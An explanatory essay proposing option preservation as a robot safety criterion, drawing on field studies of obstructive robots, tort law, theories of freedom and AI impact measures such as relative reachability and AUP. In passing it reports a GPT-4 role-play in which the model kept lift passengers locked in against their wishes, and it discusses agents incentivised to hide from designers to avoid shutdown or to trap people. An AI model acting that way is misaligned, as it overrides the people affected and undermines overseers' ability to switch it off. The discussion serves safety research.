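# Preserving Other People's Options as a Safety Criterion for Robots and Other Embodied Agents

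## What does it mean to take away someone's options without hurting them?

Robots now clean airports, carry hospital supplies and deliver food along pavements. They can limit what people are able to do without hitting anyone, by standing where people need to walk or holding the lift they need to take. Safety is usually judged by whether a robot hits anyone. Preserving other people's options is a proposed further requirement that robots and other agents with bodies should not needlessly reduce what the people around them can still do. Two bodies of work are relevant. Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, have proposed impact measures, which quantify how much an action changes what an agent can still achieve. Building and fire codes protect egress, the way out of a building to a safe place outside.

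In the basic case, a person is in a room whose only door leads directly to a kitchen, a washroom and a staircase. A robot finishes delivering a parcel for someone else in the building and parks in the doorway, blocking it. The robot has touched nobody and the person is unhurt, but they can no longer reach any of those three places.

An option is something a person can bring about from their current situation, such as reaching a place or finishing a task. (This differs from an "option" in reinforcement learning, which is a packaged skill that an agent can call up.) The person doesn't have to want the option. If a robot blocks the way to the kitchen, someone who meant to stay in the room all afternoon still loses the option of going there. An obstruction occurs when something removes or delays an option by occupying or closing the way to it.

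The person in the room is a bystander, someone the robot affects but is not there to serve. The user is whoever ordered the parcel. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using the example of a nurse's robotic assistant that gets in a patient's way. They point out that the assistant can do this without intending to or even registering it, since it may treat the bystander's lost flexibility as just another part of the environment.

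The blocked door is also a side effect, a change to the world that the robot's task did not call for. The standard example is a robot that breaks a vase while taking the shortest path across a room. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, trace such accidents to incomplete objectives. If the objective covers only the parcel, it gives the robot no reason to avoid blocking the door. Unlike the broken vase, the blocked door can interfere with a person's plans. The loss is also easy to miss, because the parcel arrived on time. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) notes that side effects that don't interfere with the assigned task are typically hard to identify at design time.

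Cases like these occur in practice. For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) filmed six hours of footage of two cleaning-robot systems at work in a large European airport. In one clip, a robot mops back and forth about a metre from a busy toilet entrance, heads between a couple and their bags, and then stops in front of the toilet door while people are trying to get in and out. The robots mostly avoided collisions, and the delays were short. Brown and colleagues chose clips that showed problems, so the clips don't show how often the robots obstruct people.

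### Four ways to lose an option

The parked robot removes the three options outright. Robots often affect people's options less severely, and a rule written for the parked robot could easily fail to cover these milder effects.

A person loses an option when nothing they can do will bring it about. *From Imitation to Alignment*, a 2026 paper on FlowPilot, a navigation system for pavement robots, reports that in narrow passages with pedestrians and other robots around, FlowPilot sometimes failed to find a way past and kept stopping until an intervention changed the scene. Even though nobody parked the robot there, a pedestrian who can't squeeze past it could lose that route until someone intervenes.

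Delay is the more common complaint, and lifts are an obvious place to look for it. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates human porters and robots that call the same lifts and wait when all of them are busy. With two lifts, adding robots cut the share of late deliveries by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on how long each lift took per trip. With a single lift and a four-minute cycle, every run ended with some requests unfinished, with or without the robots. So robots need not make delays worse, but a delay can become a loss when there is only one route. The simulation omits passenger traffic, so its figures don't include the delay to visitors who wait while a robot uses the lift.

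Sometimes people can still do what they planned, and on time, but with more effort. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, found that pedestrians typically stepped aside, slowed down or changed direction while the robot held its course. One robot honked repeatedly at a person handing out leaflets, yet made a silent detour around a barking dog. Everyone still gets where they are going, and each detour is trivial, but the effort adds up across a day and a crowd. It is presumably greater for someone on crutches than for someone who can easily step off the kerb.

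The last and least visible way is to make someone's options depend on another's permission. Suppose the robot in the doorway rolls aside whenever the person asks. The person can reach all three places again, but only if the robot moves. The philosopher Philip Pettit describes the human version in a lecture handout, *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom* (2009). Someone may lock, jam or hide a door, or a door-keeper may leave every door open out of goodwill but be able to shut them at any time. Pettit argues that a person who relies on such goodwill is not free. Even if one doubts that, the person's situation has changed, because getting out now depends on a speech recogniser, a network connection and the operator's latest instructions to the robot.

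"Consent" is a loose word here, since people can depend on a robot that has no will of its own. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces an old exchange with GPT-4 that shows how such dependence can go wrong. The prompts cast the model as a lift operator bound by the "three laws of robotics", with an epidemic and a lockdown outside. It chose to keep the doors shut. Hours later in the story, with the passengers shouting and trying to pry the doors open, it still reasoned that letting them out might do more harm than keeping them in. GPT-4 is long obsolete and the lift was fictional, but the story has a machine that meant well, in whatever sense that applies, and passengers with no other exit.

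### What a body adds

Software without a body can also take away people's options. Yang and colleagues mention a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for one manager. Unlike a program, which can stop when its work is done, a robot still takes up space afterward.

A robot can also bring other obstacles with it, even if it never moves. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a stationary robot in a church. Crowds gathered to watch other people talk to it, which can disrupt movement through the building, and some visitors walked into the cordoned-off area, among the power cables, to photograph the church.

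A robot's mass also matters, because a person can move a chair that blocks a door but may not be able to move a robot. The lighter models in Omron's *LD Series* of indoor mobile robots weigh 62 kilograms with the battery, which is too heavy for some people to shift. The *Liberty SC50 fact sheet* (2019) lists that floor-cleaning robot, from the same product line as the larger airport machine, as 76 centimetres wide, which nearly fills an ordinary doorway. With a full tank it weighs roughly 410 kilograms, not counting the operator included in the manufacturer's total, and few people could push it aside.

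Users can also get stuck behind a heavy robot. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), blind participants walked with a guide robot that several times detected a slanted wall too late and got stuck. It kept announcing an obstacle. Actors playing passers-by moved it by hand, but only after the participants explained what was wrong. Several participants said afterwards that they would be uncomfortable asking real strangers to move the robot because of its weight.

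A robot can also operate parts of a building, such as its doors. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* (2026) tests a robot that presses door buttons, yields to people crossing the threshold and carries items such as a water bottle or a torch. Such a robot can give people options they did not have, but it can also fail at a door during an emergency. In one of ten trials with an obstacle on the approach, the robot's internal map wrongly showed the threshold as closed off, and the robot could not plan a way through.

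### Why avoiding collisions is not enough

A parked robot satisfies collision avoidance. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) sets out what "no collisions" could mean and proves that a broad class of controllers achieves it. Static safety requires that the robot never hit a stationary obstacle. Passive safety extends this to moving obstacles, but requires only that the robot not be in contact with anything while it is moving. A stationary robot meets this condition whatever happens around it, so a robot parked in the only doorway is passively safe for as long as it stays there.

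Mitsch and colleagues recognised part of the problem, which is that a passively safe robot may still "stop in unsafe places", for instance where an approaching vehicle has no time to brake. They therefore prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot also leaves others enough room to avoid the collision themselves. This doesn't help the person in the room, who walks up to the door, sees the robot, stops in good time and turns round. Mitsch and colleagues also prove that a safe robot can still make progress, reaching its waypoints and getting across intersections. This guarantee covers the robot's options, and they offer no equivalent for the people it meets.

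Testers also often rank blocking a person as better than hitting them. *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning*, a 2024 study of hospital robots, describes a test in which the robot was supposed to back out of a narrow corridor and let a person through. When it merely stopped in the corridor, the paper called the result "satisfactory as opposed to the collision". That ranking is surely right, but the robot was still in the person's way.

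Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026), in *RESONATE*, ran 320 physical experiments with a robot moving among people. They defined success as the robot reaching its goal without a collision, so a robot whose goal was the doorway would succeed by parking there, even if it blocked people's way. They recorded the robot's path length, its time to goal, its distance from nearby people and a modelled measure of social pressure, and asked participants to rate the robot's behaviour. None of their ten numerical metrics measured whether the people got where they were going, or how late.

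Collision counts are also a weak measure because people are good at getting out of the way. Wenzel and Probst (2025), in *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot*, simulated two agents walking straight at each other from 20 metres apart. In one run the robot held its course and the simulated human did all the dodging; in another they swapped roles. The average clearing distance was 1.18 metres in both runs, and the other standard measures of distance and predicted collision were also identical. The robot scored slightly better on measures of smooth motion when it did not yield.

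*Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2023) describes a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its own goals while enabling other agents to achieve theirs. This comes close to requiring robots to preserve people's options, but the paper treats accommodating other people's goals as part of understanding other agents, and its safety principle is about injury and damage. Whether blocking someone's way counts as a safety problem matters in practice, because avoiding collisions can conflict with keeping the way clear. A robot that stops in a doorway avoids a collision, but to clear the doorway it must start moving again with people close by.

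### States, actions and values at the door

Measuring lost options numerically requires a few formal concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. The doorway example can illustrate all of them.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here there are eight states, given by where the person is (the room or one of the three places outside) and where the robot is (in the doorway or beside it). An action is what someone does in one time step. The person can stay put or head for one of the three places outside. When the robot is beside the doorway, these four actions lead to four different states. When it is in the doorway, the person can still attempt all four but always ends up in the room.

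A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The robot's policy is to stay where it is once the parcel is delivered. A reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and designers use it to express the task. If the robot gets 1 for the delivery and 0 for everything afterwards, it earns as much by staying in the doorway as by moving beside it. If designers also subtract 0.01 for each movement, to save the battery, staying in the doorway earns more than anything else it can do.

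Discounting makes later rewards count for less. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and each further step of waiting multiplies a reward by γ. The value function V adds up the discounted rewards that an agent can expect from a state s if it follows a policy π:

V^π(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after that, and E is the average over random outcomes. The optimal value function gives the value of each state under the best available policy. A Q-value is the same sum with the first action fixed.

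Now take the person's side. Say they want to reach the kitchen, which is worth 1 to them on arrival, and let γ be 0.9. With the way clear, the Q-value of stepping out now is 1, and that of waiting one step before going is 0.9. What their position in the room is worth depends on the robot:

| What the robot does | What the person does | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Waits beside the door | Steps straight out | 1 |
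| Stays in the doorway for good | Remains in the room | 0 |
| Leaves the doorway after ten steps | Waits, then goes | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 |
| Leaves a tight gap | Squeezes past, at a cost of 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Moves aside when asked | Spends one step asking, then goes | 0.9 |

The value drops when an option disappears, is delayed or becomes harder to use, but it drops only slightly when the option comes to depend on the robot's consent. The 0.9 in the last row is higher than the value for the tight gap, but it reflects only the time spent asking and holds only while the robot keeps its present policy. If the robot had a policy of ignoring requests, the value would drop to 0, even though nothing in the room had moved. To detect dependence, one has to compare the person's values across the different policies the robot might come to follow.

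These figures are for someone who wants the kitchen. Someone who wants the washroom or the stairs has a different reward, and so a different value function, and the robot will usually not know which place the person wants. This makes no difference when the robot is parked in the doorway, because all three values fall from 1 to 0.

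## Is blocking someone wrong when no harm follows?

Suppose the robot parks in the doorway for two hours while the person in the room sleeps, and nobody tries the door. If blocking people is wrong only when it makes their day worse, the robot did nothing wrong. The two main reasons to disagree are that options are useful because nobody knows in advance which ones people will need, and that having an option may be worth something even to a person who never uses it.

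### Options as insurance

At two o'clock the robot can't know that the person will sleep until four. Suppose there is a 70% chance that they stay put and, for each of the three places outside, a 10% chance that they want to go there. Reaching the place they want is worth 1 to them. Blocking the doorway then reduces their expected value by 0.3, while blocking only the way to the kitchen reduces it by 0.1. This expected loss is the instrumental value of the blocked options. It is the same even if the person sleeps until four, because it depends on what the robot knew when it parked.

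The robot could try to learn where this person wants to go and keep only that path clear. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, advise against relying on this, because people's goals change, can't be reliably identified and are hard to predict. They propose that an AI system protect people's ability to reach many possible goals. In their measure of human power, someone who can choose with certainty among k goals has log₂ k bits. Ignoring walking time, the person in the room has 2 bits when the way is clear (three places to go, plus staying) and none when the robot blocks it.

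On the instrumental argument, an option matters only if someone might use it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues describe an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it for its whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it. This delays or stops anyone else who needs the tool, but it does no harm if nobody else is working that day. A robot parked in the doorway of a locked and empty building also does no harm. But robots can rarely be certain that nobody will need what they are blocking, so the argument covers most real cases.

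### Options nobody uses

Amartya Sen, the economist who developed the capability approach to welfare, gives a reason to care about unused options too. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he compares a rich person who fasts with a destitute person who starves. They may eat equally little, but only the rich person could have chosen to eat. Sen calls the things a person manages to do or be "functionings", and the combinations of functionings open to them their "capability". He argues that an assessment of how someone is doing should consider their capability as well as their functionings. A person who sleeps all afternoon behind a door blocked by a parked robot has less capability than one who sleeps behind a clear door, because they could not have gone to the kitchen.

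Under this approach, what counts as an option also depends on the person. If the robot leaves a 60-centimetre gap beside it, most adults can still reach the kitchen, but most wheelchair users cannot.

If unused options matter, a designer needs a way to tell which of two sets of options is better to have. Economists have studied this as the problem of ranking opportunity sets. Ryan's lecture slides *Freedom* (2012) rank set A at least as high as set B if A offers at least as much freedom of opportunity. One way to rank sets is by indirect utility, which values a set by its best option, so losing everything except your favourite option counts as no loss. Another is to count the options.

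Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave counting as the only possible ranking:

- Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they compare.

In the room example, the first axiom ties the kitchen alone with the washroom alone. Adding the stairs to both means that kitchen-and-stairs ties with washroom-and-stairs, and repeating this step with other options makes all pairs tie. A pair ranks above a single option, so adding a third option to both sides ranks a trio above a pair, and so on. Only the number of options matters. Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this a "naive principle". Heitzig and Potham's log₂ k gives the same ranking when each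 goal can be reached with certainty, so in this simple case it faces the same objections.

Sen objected that counting options leaves out how good they are, so three dreadful options rank equally with three excellent ones. By this measure, a robot blocking the broom cupboard would be as bad as a robot blocking the washroom. This result comes from the first axiom, which ranks all single options equally.

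Counting also ignores how different the options are. In a room with two adjacent doors to the same corridor and a third door to a staircase, losing one corridor door hardly matters, but a count of doors treats it like losing the staircase door. The third axiom causes the problem here, because a corridor door adds much less for someone who already has the other one than for someone who has only the staircase door. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) proposed comparing sets of options by the range they span, and looked for ways to settle conflicts between range and number.

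The philosopher Ian Carter agrees only in part. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that freedom has "non-specific" value, meaning that having more of it is valuable apart from the value of any particular thing one is free to do. Carter thinks a measure that weights each option by how good it is measures the goodness of the options and no longer treats freedom as a separate consideration. To account for variety, he counts physical actions, according to their extent in space and time, and asks which combinations of them a person could perform. The second corridor door then adds little, because nearly everything beyond it was already available through the first.

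However, physical extent is a poor guide to how much a robot's obstruction matters. A robot that closes off half of an empty car park removes far more possible movement than one that blocks a washroom, but almost anyone would rather lose access to the car park. Carter gives a reason to think that unused options have some value, but a robot would need another way to estimate how much.

### A closed footway and a locked room

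In *Bird v Jones* (1845), the English court of Queen's Bench had to distinguish the loss of one route from the loss of all of them. A bridge company had fenced off part of the public footway on Hammersmith Bridge in London and charged spectators for seats to watch a boat race. Bird wanted to walk through. Jones, the company's clerk, caught him by the coat, but Bird climbed over the fence, and two policemen then stopped him from going further. He knew he could turn back and cross by the carriageway, but he stayed for about half an hour, tried to force his way past, assaulted Jones and was taken into custody. The court had to decide whether the half-hour before the scuffle was an imprisonment.

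Three of the four judges held that it was not imprisonment. Coleridge reasoned that a prison must have a boundary that the prisoner cannot leave. The residents of a street would be prisoners if someone walled up both ends overnight, but not if someone walled up only one end, even with an armed force posted there. Williams knew of no case in which a man counted as imprisoned while he had a way out. Patteson defined imprisonment as a total restraint of liberty, "for however short a time", but he added that blocking a person in one direction still wrongs them if they had a right to go that way, and that they could sue over it. The majority therefore held that Bird had suffered a different and lesser wrong than imprisonment.

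Lord Denman, the Chief Justice, dissented. Bird had a right to use the footway, and Denman didn't see why permission to do something else should make up for losing it. He thought a man locked in a room is still a prisoner even if he could escape by climbing out of a window or wading through water. He also doubted that the carriageway was open, since whoever closed one route by force might have closed the other too. This doubt is close to Pettit's worry about the door-keeper who leaves every door open out of goodwill.

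The majority's distinction has lasted. Lady Hale used it for the UK Supreme Court in *R (Jalloh) v Secretary of State* (2020), holding that a man under a night-time curfew was imprisoned because, unlike Bird, he had nowhere else to go. Her judgment also recounts an Australian case in which a union picket surrounded a protesters' camp. The protesters were not imprisoned, because they could have left by a bush track. The American Law Institute's *Restatement 2d on Torts* likewise does not count stopping someone from going in one particular direction as imprisonment.

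English judges have accepted that a person can be imprisoned without knowing it. But under the *Restatement*, the person must be conscious of the confinement or harmed by it, so someone who slept through it unharmed would have no claim. Both normally require intent to confine, although English law may extend to negligence. A robot that merely happens to stop in someone's way may therefore not imprison them in the legal sense, even if it limits their options.

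A person who sues over a blocked public road usually has to prove a loss. In *Ranhamy v. Wijehamy* (1911), a case from Ceylon, the plaintiff had to show "special damage" beyond the general inconvenience to the public, and he pointed to a two-mile detour to his paddy fields and the cost of hiring cattle. Someone suing for false imprisonment doesn't need to show any such damage. This suggests a strict rule against robots shutting people in and a more lenient one for closing one of several routes.

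### Harm or only risk?

On what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula:

harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

U measures how good the outcome is for the person. "Actual" is what happened, and "default" is what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action instead. E averages over the ways things might have gone under the default, given what actually happened. Taking the maximum with 0 stops benefits in some cases from cancelling harms in others.

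Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment 80% survive. The first harms nobody, but 10% of patients given the second die when they would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1.

If the robot's default is to wait beside the door, the sleeper's afternoon goes the same whether or not the robot blocks the exit, so the harm calculated at four o'clock is zero. The expected harm calculated at two o'clock, using the earlier figures, was 0.3. On this account, blocking an exit that nobody turns out to need creates a risk of harm but does no harm.

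That verdict depends on what goes into U, though. Richens and colleagues let U depend on the state of the world, and a designer could include the state of the door. If being shut in lowers U by 0.05 whether or not the person notices, the robot harmed the sleeper by 0.05. The formula takes U as an input, so anyone who uses it has to decide first whether unused options have value.

The choice of default matters just as much. If a designer makes "park wherever the task ends" the default, a robot that does so in a doorway harms nobody by definition. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that a doctor who prescribes the standard drug and sets off a rare, severe allergic reaction has harmed the patient, even though prescribing it was the obvious default. They use a default level of utility instead. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level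 and an alternative would have caused a better outcome. Not tipping an American waiter harms the waiter, who could expect a tip, but deciding not to give a friend a set of golf clubs doesn't harm the friend, who had no reason to expect them. By this standard, people in an office can presumably expect its exits to be clear, while a guest in a friend's cluttered workshop may have to climb over things.

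Beckers and colleagues also cover cases where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose a second robot was about to park in the same doorway and would have arrived a few seconds later. A simple comparison with what would otherwise have happened shows almost no harm, so each robot in a fleet could be excused because another would have done the same. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the second robot never blocked the door, so the first robot counts as the cause. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a more complicated version of their own definition. They reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for all but simple models.

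### Every body is in somebody's way

One objection to protecting options is that anything with a body takes some option away from somebody. A robot on a pavement stops everyone else from standing in the same spot, and so does a pedestrian. If designers penalised a robot for every option it removed, it would usually do best to stay in its dock.

English courts have met this problem in almost exactly this form. The High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ziegler* (2019), about protesters who blocked roads near an arms fair, reviews the older cases. Under one of them, any stopping on the highway is on its face an obstruction, unless it is too small to matter. In another, Lord Irvine pointed out that a rigid view of what people may do on the highway would make trespassers of two friends who stop in the street to talk. The courts' way out was to punish only deliberate and unreasonable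 obstruction. What is reasonable depends on how long the obstruction lasts, where it is, what it is for, and whether it gets in anyone's way or merely could. (The Supreme Court reversed the result by a majority in 2021, as Parsons recounts in *Examining protestors rights*, but the dispute was about the right to protest, which doesn't help a parked robot.)

A court can weigh all this afterwards, with witnesses. A robot has to choose where to stop, so it needs something narrower.

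The criterion could count only important options, such as getting out of the building or reaching a toilet. This would exclude the square metre of pavement. But someone has to decide which options are important, and Heitzig and Potham note that listing fundamental capabilities is difficult. Losing access to the kitchen is trivial for most people but serious for a diabetic whose insulin is in the fridge. The approach seems most promising for exits, because nearly everyone needs them in an emergency and they don't move.

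Counting only lasting losses is simpler to program, and it allows a robot to cross a corridor in front of someone. But it fails when time is short. Blocking a doorway for two minutes could be disastrous in a fire, while standing on a lawn for an hour hardly matters. It also allows a robot to hold up the same person for thirty seconds, forty times a day. And a robot that breaks down in a doorway can cause a lasting loss it didn't plan.

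The most convincing reply, and the nearest to *Bird v Jones*, is to count only losses that leave the person without a reasonable alternative. This explains why a robot may stand in a wide corridor but not in the only doorway. Deciding what counts as an alternative still requires some judgement about importance. The next patch of pavement is a reasonable alternative to this one, but another way into the kitchen doesn't help someone who has to get out of the building.

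The other way out also has to be reasonable for the person being blocked. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 15 Pointers*, a set of notes to a tort textbook, suggests that a five-minute detour is probably reasonable at midday but perhaps not late at night along an unlit path. Stairs are no alternative to a ramp for someone in a wheelchair. The person also has to know about the other way out. In a 2018 draft for the next *Restatement*, Cardi and Simons treat a physical barrier as confining anyone who doesn't know about a readily available safe exit.

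A robot that checks only its own effect can misjudge whether it is trapping someone. If a room has two doors and a robot stops in each, either robot could reason that the person inside can use the other door, even though both are blocked and the person can't get out. The test has to cover everything blocking the way at the time, including other robots.

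## How do attainable utility and relative reachability measure lost options?

Alignment researchers developed impact measures mainly to keep agents from breaking things, such as a vase in a robot's path. These measures are usually penalties subtracted from the agent's reward. The two best known, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP), measure changes in the agent's own abilities, so they work well for a broken vase but badly for a blocked doorway.

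Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most such proposals in one form:

total reward = task reward − λ × deviation from the baseline

The baseline is a comparison case, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A designer has to choose the baseline, how to measure deviation from it, and the weight λ (lambda).

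Penalizing irreversible actions is more flexible than forbidding them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that an agent forbidden to do anything irreversible could never make an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a suitable penalty, the agent would still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty, but it wouldn't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

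### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues begin with how easily an agent can get from one state x to another state y:

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π. Reachability, R, is 1 if the agent is already at y, is multiplied by γ for each step needed to get there, and is 0 if the agent can never reach y. If γ is 1, R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y, however many steps it takes.

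In the doorway example, suppose γ is 0.9, the person is asleep in the room, and the robot needs one step to move between the doorway and the spot beside it. When the robot is in the doorway, its current state has reachability 1, and the state in which it waits beside the door has reachability 0.9. In the other six states, the person is outside the room. The robot can't carry the sleeping person out, so those states have reachability 0 whether it parks in the doorway or beside it.

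An older approach penalised the agent by 1 − R(current state; baseline state), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. Any irreversible action raises this penalty to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases incurs the same penalty as breaking one. Once a task requires one irreversible action, the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid further damage.

Relative reachability avoids this by going through all the states and averaging the shortfalls:

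d = (1/|S|) × Σ over states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. Suppose the robot would be beside the door in the baseline but is actually in the doorway. The reachability of being beside the door has dropped from 1 to 0.9, a shortfall of 0.1. The reachability of being in the doorway has risen from 0.9 to 1, and the maximum with 0 turns this gain into a zero. The average over eight states is 0.1/8 = 0.0125.

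Relative reachability counts only losses because making a state easier to reach does no damage. Ignoring gains also stops them from cancelling losses. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, which measures in bits how much an agent's actions influence future states. If an agent destroys one possibility and creates another, its empowerment may stay the same, but relative reachability still counts the loss.

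The plain average weights every state equally, so it has the same flaw as counting options. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. They acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical outside very small worlds, because it requires computing how reachable every state is from every other.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of goals. Besides the task reward R, the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which the agent is not meant to pursue. For each of them the agent learns Q-values. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted auxiliary reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The penalty adds up how far an action shifts these values from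 where doing nothing, written ∅, would leave them:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The size of this sum depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the total value available after doing nothing:

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Because of the scaling, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change the penalty. The scaling also makes λ = 1 a meaningful threshold in the test worlds. Reaching the goal there ends the episode and reduces all the auxiliary values to zero, so the penalty before scaling equals the scale. Finishing the task therefore earns 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes it.

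The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything people care about, and Turner and colleagues generated them at random. They reasoned that many goals depend on the same things, as when spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor. An agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals will therefore probably also protect its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

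Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Suppose that doing nothing would let the designers switch the agent off. Once off, it cannot pursue any goals, so hiding from the designers raises all its auxiliary values. A penalty on losses alone would not penalise hiding. But AUP also discourages welcome changes. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an impact penalty would discourage a chemical plant's control system from using a costless way it has found to capture carbon dioxide.

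### Future tasks

A third method gives a bonus for what the agent could do next. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the agent expects to receive another, unknown task in the same environment after the current one. The bonus in state s is

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), where Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would take to get there. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, and β sets how much future tasks matter. An agent that breaks the vase loses the bonus for every task that involves the vase.

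In this simple form, the bonus also rewards the agent for stopping other people from using things up. If someone is eating food that a future task requires, the agent can keep its bonus by taking the food away. The 2020 paper fixes this by adding an imaginary second agent that has followed the baseline policy all along. The real agent is now rewarded for a future task only when both agents have reached its goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the task's value is γ^max(n, n′). The real agent therefore gains nothing by reaching the goal first, and a task that the imaginary agent could never complete is worth nothing. When actions have no random effects, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

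In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) gives a general reason for building agents this way. He models an agent that works towards a provisional goal until a human reveals the true one. Its best policy balances the reward it expects before then, averaged over all the goals it might have, against its ability to pursue whichever goal is revealed. In this model, the agent keeps its options open for whoever will give it instructions later.

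### What counts as doing nothing

All these methods need a baseline, and each of the usual three can give an agent a reason to misbehave.

| Baseline | Comparison case | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent may prevent changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The present world if the agent had never acted | The agent may undo its own work |
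| Stepwise inaction | The present world if the agent had skipped its latest action | The agent may not clean up after earlier actions |

The first problem is an interference incentive. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) define interference as departing from the baseline policy for a purpose other than the task. An incentive to interfere exists if some other policy would earn more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero. In their standard example, a customer at a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant will eat the dish at the end of the belt. Eating it can't be undone, so an agent designed to preserve the starting state takes the dish away.

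An interference incentive could lead the robot in the doorway example to trap someone on purpose. Suppose the robot starts beside the door, and the person wakes up and is about to go home for good. Once they leave, the robot can no longer reach any state in which they are in the room. Relative reachability with a starting-state baseline penalizes the robot for losing those states, and the robot can avoid most of the penalty by standing in the doorway and keeping the person in.

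The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the person would also have left if the robot had done nothing. But it creates an incentive for offsetting. Suppose an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. The agent can therefore avoid further penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

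Under stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized once for each action, when it takes it, and gains nothing by reversing the action later, even when it should. In the 2020 paper's example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. From then on, the default outcome includes the broken vase, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the task and relying on the task reward to stop the agent from undoing its work. Lindner and colleagues object that this could also reward the agent for avoiding shutdown, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

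Both inaction baselines also depend on doing nothing being harmless, which it often isn't for an agent already in motion. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. The stepwise baseline therefore includes a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee on the seats, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but such a rule is hard to state without knowing the task. Lindner and colleagues add that starting the comparison earlier doesn't help if the agent took over a moving car from a human driver.

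An indoor robot can stop without crashing, but it may stop in a bad place. If "doing nothing" means halting and the robot is halfway through a doorway, the baseline includes a blocked door. Driverless cars that stop in front of emergency crews raise the same problem on a larger scale.

### Results in small worlds

The early experiments used gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes under each combination of baseline and deviation measure. They averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. In the sushi world, relative reachability and an AUP-style penalty both scored 0 with a starting-state baseline, because the agents took the dish. Both scored close to 1 with either inaction baseline. In another world, a box stood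 in the agent's way, and taking the shortest route meant pushing it into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. Agents with no penalty or with the older all-or-nothing penalty took that route. Agents with relative reachability or the AUP-style penalty took a slightly longer route and pushed the box somewhere it could be retrieved.

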